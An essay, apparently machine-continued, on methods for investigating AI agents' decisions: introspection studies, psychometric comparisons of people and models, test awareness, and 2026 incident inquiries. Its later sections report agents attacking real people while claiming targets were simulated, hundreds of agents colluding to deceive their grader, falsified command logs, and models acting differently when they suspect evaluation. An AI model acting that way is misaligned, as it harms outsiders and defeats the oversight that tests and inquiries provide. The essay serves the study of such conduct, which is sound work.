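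In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues replaced the open question with one that is easier to score. They showed a model ten words and either injected a concept at one of them or did nothing. The model had to give the position of the injection or answer "none". They scored only the first word fragment of the answer, so the model had no text of its own to draw on. Across different ways of labelling the positions, three open models found the right one 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They also reported an injection in 11% to 37% of the trials that had none.

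Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. One group of 32 heads affected whether the model reported a position. A later group of one or two heads helped select which position it reported. The researchers gave the two groups activations from injections at different positions. The models reported the second group's position 38% to 40% of the time and the first group's 3% to 5%.

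They also tested whether models detect any large disturbance. Random vectors of the same size produced no more reports than doing nothing, and the models almost never located them. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But they had chosen their concepts from a much larger set because the models located those concepts well, and they didn't select the random vectors this way. The result rules out size alone as the explanation, though the models could still have a detector that responds to some kinds of unusual activity and not others.

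They also did not repeat Singh's misleading prompt. Their closest control replaced one of the ten words with another, but a different word is hardly unusual in a list of unrelated words.

Lindsey can still claim that a change inside some models can cause them to correctly report that a change occurred, without any clue in the text. Singh and colleagues accept that this meets the requirement of privileged access, but they argue that nobody has shown that the models represent their own states as such. They don't claim to have shown that the models lack such representations. They point out that a system could monitor its own thoughts without knowing where those thoughts came from, so failing their test doesn't rule out introspection. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection, so part of the dispute is about what the word "introspection" means. For an investigator,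 an agent's report that something unusual has happened deserves more weight than its description of what happened.

If an agent doesn't report a state, that is weak evidence that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a pain state into models. The state changed their behaviour and remained detectable at the point where they formed their answers, and the models could learn to name it without error. Yet the questions produced almost no more reports of it than matched controls did (the only excess was 2.2 percentage points), so an activation probe would have found a state that an interview missed.

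A missing report could also mean that the test is too insensitive. To check for this, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes a model trained to detect injections. That model scored a d′ of 5.15 on new injections, so the test can detect the ability when a model has it.

### The parts used to decide and to report

An injected thought about bread is very different from an agent's reasons for a decision. Atkinson and colleagues studied a model's reports about preferences that did affect its choices, and asked whether the same parts of the model produced both the reports and the choices. They used the method of Plunkett and colleagues, in which a model learns to make the choices that fictional characters with hidden preferences would make. Their main model was Qwen3-32B, whose weights are public.

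The correlations below measure how closely the model's choices matched the hidden preferences and how closely its reports matched its choices. Both are given for two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training.

| Checkpoint | Choices and hidden preferences | Reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The training never included self-reports. Accurate self-reports emerged much later than good choices, so the researchers had two versions of the same model that made similar choices, but only the later version gave accurate reports.

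The training had changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The team removed the adapter one layer at a time and found that the preferences appeared five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suspected that the parts of a model that put information into words can use it only if it appears early enough. To test this, they used the smaller Qwen3-14B, which did not learn to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers but became markedly more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

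The researchers next looked for a sign of grounding that didn't depend on what a report said. They took characters that neither checkpoint had seen and trained two small adapters for each, one on top of each checkpoint, using the same data. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose accurately but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported faithfully. For each model, they estimated how much every part of the small adapter contributed to the choice, then did the same for the report. This gave them two lists of scores, a and b, which they compared:

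similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two scores for each part and adds the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the scores' overall size. The similarity is 1 if the choice and the report rely on the same parts in the same proportions, and 0 if they rely on entirely different parts.

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.16 to 0.36. In the faithful models, layer 38 contributed most to both the choice and the report. In the unfaithful ones, layer 38 contributed most to the report and layer 49 to the choice.

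These scores are only estimates of what each part does, so the team also tested them by intervention. They ranked the parts by importance for one task, switched on only the highest-ranked ones and measured the effect on the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect.

Comparing the parts of the model that produced a choice with the parts that produced the agent's explanation could help check an interview answer without trusting it. Suppose the purchasing agent says that late deliveries decided its choice. If the same parts produced both the choice and the answer, the answer is more likely to be grounded. If the parts differ, the agent may have picked a plausible reason from the file, even if that reason happens to be true. The investigator can make this comparison without understanding the answer or knowing the agent's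 real reasons. But high similarity doesn't guarantee an accurate answer, because the agent could draw on the right information and still describe it badly.

The method is not ready for use in judging a single agent. Similarity scores varied widely among the faithful models (standard deviation 0.26) and less among the unfaithful ones (0.10). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, about 71% of faithful models and 12% of unfaithful ones would score above 0.2. About 41% of faithful models and almost no unfaithful ones would score above 0.4. A score above 0.4 would therefore be good evidence of faithfulness, but a lower score would be only weak evidence of unfaithfulness. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some faithful models with low scores may be giving correct reports that are not grounded.

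All the faithful models in this comparison were built on the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier, so the comparison alone can't separate faithfulness from anything else that changed between the checkpoints.

The setting was also narrow. Each character's preferences were a weighted sum of five attributes, and a small adapter held everything the model had learned about them. The purchasing agent has no such adapter, since its knowledge of Harlow comes from the file. An investigator who compared all the parts of the model would also detect abilities that both tasks need, such as reading English. She would therefore need a baseline, such as the similarity between the choice and an answer to an unrelated question about the same file. She would also need to test the method on decisions whose causes she had already established by rerunning them.

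### Who can make these measurements

All of this requires access to the activations, and most of it requires the ability to change them. Anyone with suitable computers can do this work on an open model, but usually only the developer can do it on a closed one. Zou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight graphics processors, though their largest model had only 12 billion weights.

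A company that rents its purchasing agent through a commercial service gets only the agent's text and perhaps some probabilities. It could ask the developer to make the measurements, but the developer has an interest in the result. The investigator should choose the decisions herself and include some whose causes she knows from rerunning the agent but has not disclosed to the developer. The company could also run the same task on an open model and measure that model instead, but the results might not hold for the agent it uses.

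## Whether people and AI systems can share a score scale

An investigator who can see only an agent's answers can still give it a test made for people and compare its score with theirs. She might conclude that the agent reasons better than 80% of adults, or takes more risks than most. Such conclusions require measurement invariance: a person and a machine with the same level of a trait must have the same chance of giving each response. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition:

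F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the set of answers, F is their probability distribution, ξ is the trait, y is a particular level of it and g is the group. In words, once the investigator knows a subject's level of the trait, learning whether the subject is a person or a machine should not help her predict its answers.

### Equal scores from unequal abilities

Item response theory, a family of statistical models used in many exams, treats the chance of a right answer as a function of the subject's ability and the question's difficulty:

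P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the subject's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong subjects from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

Suppose a question asks how many times the letter "e" appears in a paragraph. People see letters, but a language model receives word fragments, so the question might have a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for models. A person with an ability of 0 and a model with an ability of 1 would then each get half of such questions right. Using the human difficulty to score the model would underestimate its ability. On questions with a difficulty of 0 for both and a = 1, the person would score 50% and the model 73%.

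Differential item functioning means that a question works differently for two groups, even among subjects of equal ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) describes a common check for it, which uses regression to predict each answer from the subject's estimated ability and group. If group still helps predict the answer once ability is accounted for, the question works differently for the two groups. But the ability estimate comes from the same test. If every question were one unit harder for models, their answers would look exactly like those of models one unit less able. Researchers therefore need some questions that they have independent reason to think are equally hard for people and language models, and such questions are difficult to find.

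Personality questionnaires have no right answers, so researchers compare factor loadings, which show how strongly each answer depends on a trait. Sühr and colleagues report loadings for the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 repetitions with GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation in people's answers and about 6% in GPT-4's. GPT-4's answers depended almost as strongly on neuroticism, with a loading of 0.24.

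GPT-4 is an old model. The researchers had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4's answers to them never varied, and the comparison treats 100 repetitions by one model as if they were 100 people.

### What counts as one subject

Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers have not agreed whether a model is an individual, a population or something else, and the answer determines what a sample contains.

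| Subject | What the sample size counts | What variation shows |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models tested | Differences between models |
| Model with its tools and instructions | Complete agents tested | Differences in the model, the software or both |
| Persona | Characters described in prompts | How the model portrays different people |
| Single run | Repeated attempts | How consistent one agent is |

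A team that gives a questionnaire to 50 models 100 times each has 5,000 completed questionnaires but only 50 subjects for studying how models differ. The effective number of subjects may be smaller, because many models are versions of the same few originals. A study of how consistent one model is has a sample of 100 runs, which provide no information about the other 49 models.

Researchers can get a larger sample by having a model act out personas, but the results depend on which model they use. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had four models act out the same demographic descriptions. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of 44 personality items had significantly different loadings. Simulated people can also be too alike. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that when nearly all of them answer the easy questions correctly,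 researchers can't reliably estimate how difficult those questions are.

As with questions asked partway through a task, tests should usually assess the whole agent. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing whole systems, but they note that if the agent can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. A fair comparison would give people the same tools.

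### Rewordings and repeated samples

A score is reliable if it stays about the same when nothing relevant changes. With an agent, both the wording of a question and the random sampling of its answer can move the score. If a researcher uses k wordings and collects n answers to each, the standard error of the average is

√(σ_w² / k + σ_s² / (kn))

where σ_w is the standard deviation between wordings and σ_s is the standard deviation between repeated answers to one wording. Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.6 points on a five-point scale. A hundred answers to one wording give an error of 0.40, while ten answers to each of ten wordings give 0.14. The researcher collects 100 answers either way, but repeating one wording doesn't reduce the error that comes from the wording itself.

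Translation can also change the score. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) gave models questionnaires in eight languages and found that scores in 43 of 112 categories differed from the English scores by 5% to 20.2%.

A reliable score can still be misleading about how a model behaves. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 models for sexism, racism and morality and found that scores were moderately reliable across wordings. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour on practical tasks, and some were negatively correlated with it.

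### Personality or a habit of agreeing

People tend to agree with statements whatever they say, an effect that *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts at around 10%, citing earlier work. Questionnaire designers can detect this by including statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used such statements to separate a trait from a response habit. On a scale from 1 to 5:

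trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

F is the average agreement with statements that indicate the trait, and R is the average agreement with statements that indicate its opposite. The invented scores below show why both are needed.

| | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Model | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

A questionnaire containing only the "worry" statements would give the person and the model the same neuroticism score. Their answers to the full set show that the person worries a lot, while the model agrees with nearly every statement.

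Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. On all five traits, F and R were negatively correlated in people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positively correlated in models (0.61 to 0.81). If ρ is the correlation, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variation between subjects, which is 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models.

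The researchers then looked at 29 measures of personality and risk-taking. Measures with few or no reversed items appeared highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency, between 0.85 and 0.96, which would normally suggest a good test in people. On measures with a balance of reversed and non-reversed items, the consistency of the models' answers fell to about zero. Decision tasks had the same problem as questionnaires. If the risky lottery is always option B, a model that prefers the letter B appears risk-seeking.

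No single correction will work for every model, because some are biased towards "yes" and others towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) likewise found strong biases in both directions.

Most of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested were open models with at most 70 billion weights. The ten commercial models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had about half as much bias on average (0.23 against 0.48). On two of the five personality traits, the typical commercial model was no more biased than the typical person. The percentages describe differences between models, so they don't show that individual models lack stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues leave that question open.

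Balanced statements also can't detect a model's tendency to describe itself favourably. A model with this tendency will reject "I worry about things" and accept "I keep my cool", just as a calm person would. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they answered more questions. It also cites two studies in which models' answers did not group into the five traits found in people. If they don't, five trait scores may be a poor summary of how a model behaves.

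### Scores for ability

Ability tests avoid some of these problems because their answers are right or wrong. In Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose such tests for ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. The tasks should be private, so that models can't have trained on them, and an independent party should check them. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks as the AI system, under the same conditions. The system's profile would then show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

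The profiles in the paper are hypothetical, and many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues announced a $200,000 competition for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas where they saw the largest gaps.

The framework deliberately focuses on what a system can accomplish, "not on how it does so". This makes sense for measuring progress towards AGI, because it lets researchers compare systems with very different designs. But an investigator can't use a profile to learn how an agent reached a decision. Burnell and colleagues class a system's typical problem-solving strategies as "propensities", which they leave for separate study.

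A percentile is also valid only if the tasks measure the same ability in people and machines. The framework lists construct validity as a source of uncertainty, but none of its three stages (testing the system, testing people and building the profile) is a test of measurement invariance.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already adapted human test batteries and published scores for AI systems. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and gave ten areas of ability 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. Both models are now old, but their results show that a total can hide very uneven abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

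Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately so that strength in one area can't hide weakness in another. They took most of their categories from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores rise and fall together among people. Scores may group differently among models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one analysis that found three underlying factors in models' results and another that found only one.

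### Rating the task instead of the subject

Zhou's team (*Nature*, 2026) avoided this dependence on a population by rating the questions. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the ratings five people agreed on.

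A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding many more level 5 questions would reduce its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability about the same. Testing other models wouldn't change its ability either. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that it can change scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human results to that index.

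The ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. According to the 2025 version by Zhou and colleagues, predictions based on the ratings had an average AUC of 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks, where 0.5 is guessing. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did as well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research, reports about 88% "accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. This may be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the percentage of correct predictions.

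Like the skill labels in the Q-matrix study, these ratings describe what a question requires, not how a model answers it. Zhou's team also rated how unusual each question was, because a model may have remembered the answer.

The levels also need an anchor in human performance before people and models can share them. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a question's level by the share p of the world's population that could answer it:

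level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 1% of people could answer is at level 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers asked a language model to estimate the global success rate from results for particular groups, such as school pupils. Its estimates were close to known results where the researchers could compare them, but they can't check the estimates for people who have never been tested. These estimates may be unreliable, since *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* cites a study in which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of questions in a Brazilian national exam.

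### Replace human tests, adapt them or keep them?

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop new ones. They compare the current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where it may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, a test is more than a list of questions, because its designers used data from a particular population to choose and score those questions.

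One reply is that strict invariance is too high a standard. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values for language models, notes that a widely used human values index also fails to meet it across countries, and that the index's creator rejects the requirement. But the index's failure is also a reason to be careful when comparing countries. Models can also fail in a more basic way. In Meyer's data, people gave opposite responses to statements with opposite meanings, while models gave similar responses to both.

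A stronger objection is that tests made for AI also need a population. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what a representative sample of models would be, or how to keep a test valid as models change. New tests can also have the same problems as old ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* used a questionnaire made for language models and still found a gap between what 25 models reported about themselves and how they behaved.

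*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, 2025) draws on research on animals. Human tests can make an AI system look more or less capable than it is, and researchers who study animals have dealt with both errors for decades. A dog that ignores a mark on its face in a mirror may lack self-recognition, or it may rely more on smell than sight. The researcher has to design a test that suits the dog and rules out simpler explanations for success. This approach fits the experiments on agents well, but language models, unlike animals, have been trained on text about the tests, so the methods need extra controls.

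*Shared Minds* (Tremblay, Marois and colleagues, 2026), a review of 363 articles, argues that people and AI have enough in common to compare directly. According to the review, both rely on statistical processing and learned associations, and both have biases, distorted memories and decisions that are hard to explain. The review also argues that critics often compare AI with an idealized human who reasons logically and understands her own mind. The choice blindness experiments support that point.

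Tremblay and colleagues accept that people and AI differ in embodiment, intentions and experience. Even without those differences, similar weaknesses wouldn't justify a shared scale, because two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. Romero and colleagues have better evidence for a shared ability scale. They cite work showing that people and AI systems tend to fail on the same questions when researchers have a good measure of difficulty. That makes a shared scale plausible for some abilities, though researchers still have to check each set of questions. The evidence for shared personality scales is much weaker.

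To test whether its purchasing agent is more cautious than its human buyers, the company could give both the same 40 choices between a cheap, risky supplier and an expensive, safe one. It could word the choices in several ways and list the safe supplier first in half of them. If the agent takes the risk most often on the same choices as the buyers, a single score for caution may be reasonable. But if the agent avoids suppliers that might deliver late and accepts ones that might fail inspection, while the buyers do the opposite, the company would need to report the two kinds of risk separately, even if both groups chose the safe supplier 70% of the time.

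## Test awareness, real use and incident inquiries

People often behave differently when they know someone is watching. Psychologists call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies of factory workers near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s, though later researchers have questioned how strongly those studies support it. A buyer who knows an auditor will read her files may check delivery records she would normally skip, in which case the audit doesn't show how she usually makes decisions.

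Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. A model may recognize this without being told and without having seen the task before. It may notice, for example, that the suppliers' names sound invented or that every file has the same date. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays OpenAI's December statement that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

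### Measuring test awareness

Researchers can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, ask the model what the task is for, or look for signs of test awareness in its activations. These methods can give very different results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to see whether they would attack people outside the exercise. The written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the model was asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment evaluation.

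The higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because the question may have led the model to work out something it hadn't considered during the task. But the 2% would miss any suspicion the model didn't write down. Giving the same transcripts to an outside reader would at least show how obvious the purpose was.

Activations can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished tests from real use in at least some layers. But tests tend to be laid out like exams, so an activation probe might detect only the layout. To rule this out, a researcher could write some tests as ordinary requests and lay out some real requests as exams.

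Anthropic also measures whether test awareness affected what the model did. An investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect test awareness to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

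The highest figure comes from AISI. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning.

| Model | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Written reasoning considers an alignment evaluation | 2% |
| Mythos 5 | Answer to a later question identifies one | 45% |
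| Mythos 5.2 | Model considers that it may be in an evaluation | 96% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Activations connect test awareness to a choice | 43% |

The last two figures come from different tests, so the gap between them doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test without acting on the suspicion. Also, a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is.

Definitions of test awareness also vary. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) includes remarks about a "sandbox" or "simulated environment". Järviniemi and colleagues count such remarks separately, because they can bias a test in the opposite direction from suspicion of being tested. A model that thinks its targets are imaginary may attack more freely than it would in real use, whereas one that suspects its conduct is being tested may hold back. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that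 the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models.

### Does suspicion change the decision?

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of the runs in which it suspects a test and 10% of the others. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the test will find a rate of

0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% ≈ 1.4%

In real use, where the agent would seldom suspect a test, the rate could be close to 10%. But if the agent broke the rule equally often whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicions wouldn't affect the result. The size of the effect therefore matters more than the 96%, and cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little information about the effect's size or direction.

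Comparing suspicious runs with unsuspicious ones is a poor way to find out. Out of 300 runs, only 12 would be unsuspicious, and even if the agent kept the rule in all 12, its true violation rate could be as high as 22%. Those 12 runs might also differ in other ways, such as being easier.

A better experiment changes how much the model suspects it is being tested while keeping the task the same. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study showing that researchers can use activation probes to manipulate test awareness as well as detect it. It also describes work by Pan and colleagues, who found that models were more deceptive when prompts were written like benchmark questions than in natural conversations, and that the difference grew with model size. The two kinds of prompts also differ in other ways, but the result is a reason not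 to assume that a model always behaves better in a test.

Anthropic tried a related manipulation in *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, published in September 2026. During an exercise that was supposed to be offline, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package on the real internet. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. The researchers went back to a point just before the model committed to this plan and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of continuations with or without the added evidence. When the researchers added a line stating that the host was live and not a replica, the model never continued with its original method, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated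 way to do the same thing.

The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't fully explain what it did. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. When investigators ask a model about its own conduct, its answers may depend partly on who it thinks will read them.

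XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes AISI and Anthropic as disagreeing about whether better training or test awareness explains why newer models did better in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The newer models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but a model might recognise that test too. Repeating the exercises after lowering the newer models' suspicion would give more convincing evidence.

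### Probes in tests and in real use

Test awareness should most distort probes in which one answer looks approved, such as questions about motives, personality questionnaires and choices between honesty and reward. It should matter less for a question about free disk space, because the best answer is the same whether or not the question is a test. Reruns with a cue removed are somewhere in between. If the purchasing agent suspects a test in both versions, the effect of its suspicion may cancel out when the investigator compares them. The effect won't cancel out if the agent pays more attention to late deliveries whenever it expects an audit.

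More realistic tests can reduce test awareness. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal a test. Such inconsistencies are hard to avoid when testing agents, because a simulator has to invent a plausible reply to every command. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of one incident because it so often recognised the simulation.

Using records of real use can partly avoid this problem. An investigator can take the exact context from a real purchase, create many branches from it and sample only the agent's next decision in each. The agent then sees no simulated replies, although any question or altered cue she adds might still look odd to the agent.

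Agents sometimes suspect a simulation even in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 0.76% for its internal traffic. Even at that rate, most claims of being in a simulation can be wrong if tests are rare. Suppose an agent calls its environment simulated in 24% of tests and 0.76% of real runs, and one run in 100 is a test. In 10,000 runs, it would make this claim in 24 tests and about 75 real runs, so about three in four of its claims would be wrong. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the agent claims that nothing is real.

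Real use also has no control group, and often no known right answer. The inquiries into agent incidents in 2026 show how much investigators can learn from the records that organisations keep.

### Thousands of messages and no witness

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the agents' decisions from more than 70,000 messages and files they exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts with full written reasoning.

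The investigators traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts lacked timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. To find out how much activity was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. About 7% of the transcripts contained command records that the agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. The investigators found no larger falsifications but couldn't rule them out.

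The investigators could not question or rerun the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers had no access either. The evidence for the agents' reasons therefore comes mainly from what they wrote at the time. METR concludes that the agents knew the attack was outside their task, and that they joined because they were generally inclined to help other agents and thought the attack would help a shared effort to deceive the program that scored their work. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which METR thinks pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

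The written reasoning is good evidence that the agents recorded these considerations before acting, but without reruns it can't show which ones influenced their actions. Rerunning the same model with a solvable task, or without messages from other agents, would have tested METR's explanation directly.

The investigators also had too much text to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents in the incident. These assistants sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been deceptive. METR calls its answers preliminary and is less confident in them than in its findings on simpler incidents. OpenAI's own reconstruction, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, drew on outside advisers and on METR's work, so agreement between the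 two reports is not fully independent confirmation.

### Rerunning an incident at AISI

AISI had an advantage in its inquiry because it could still run the model. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer, who had nothing to do with its exercise, to accept malicious code. It described him as a "persona". In August, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, AISI said the evidence about what the agent believed was mixed.

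In the later investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues started from a summary of the agent's steps up to the point where it was about to submit the code. They added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise. They then let some copies of the agent continue with simulated replies and asked others directly about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, the copies that continued the task kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", 3 of 25 still attacked. As with the airline's baggage rule, a correct answer was not enough to tell what was driving the choice.

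The gap also depended on the question. Six of seven models gave answers that conflicted with their behaviour when asked whether a real person would be harmed, but only three clearly did when asked whether the maintainer was real.

The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it continue. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave, all for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them most. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers also have such a file.

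That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks because the maintainer was real, so a model that simply reasoned badly would also tend to produce bad arguments for the wrong answer. A fairer test would include a case where the model could finish its task only if the target were real. If its errors then favored the target being real, the case for motivated reasoning would be much stronger. In Anthropic's comparison, separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each command result from the earlier package incident by itself and judged 79% to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1%. It could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so differently during the task.

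Järviniemi and colleagues also replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the original summary before running any experiments. Mythos 5 attacked anyway, so those words were not necessary for the attack. But the experiments can't show how much the words contributed to the original decision. The team is less sure about the deeper cause. It suggests that training may have rewarded reasoning that helped finish tasks, but calls its evidence indirect.

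### An agent compared with a human witness

An accident investigator who interviews a pilot, even using the Critical Decision Method, relies on the pilot's memory and cannot recover the answers she would have given at each stage of the flight. Anthropic could question Mythos 5 as it had been at many points during the package incident. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to about 88% of answers. The share later fell almost to zero, then rose to about 40% after the software summarised the model's context for the second time.

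The pilot has advantages too. She may remember a smell or a worry that no instrument recorded, while an agent has little beyond its saved context to recall. She is also still available after the flight, unlike the model OpenAI deactivated.

Leading questions are a problem with both. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models did not reliably acknowledge attempts to cheat when questioned, and described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, though some models may have misunderstood the rules. A denial is therefore poor evidence that nothing happened, and an admission still needs to be checked against the log.

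### Records to keep

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan proposed that an inquiry should consider causes in the system (such as its training), its context (such as a planted instruction) and its cognition (such as a misunderstood request). They called for activity logs, system documentation, access to the system and information about its tools. They noted that public incident reports usually lack sensitive records such as written reasoning.

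The inquiries of 2026 suggest a more specific list for anyone who wants to probe a decision later.

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The exact context before each action, including summaries | Branches from the original decision |
| Full written reasoning | A check on later explanations |
| The same model version, with its settings and software | Questions and reruns |
| The time of each action | The order of events across several agents |
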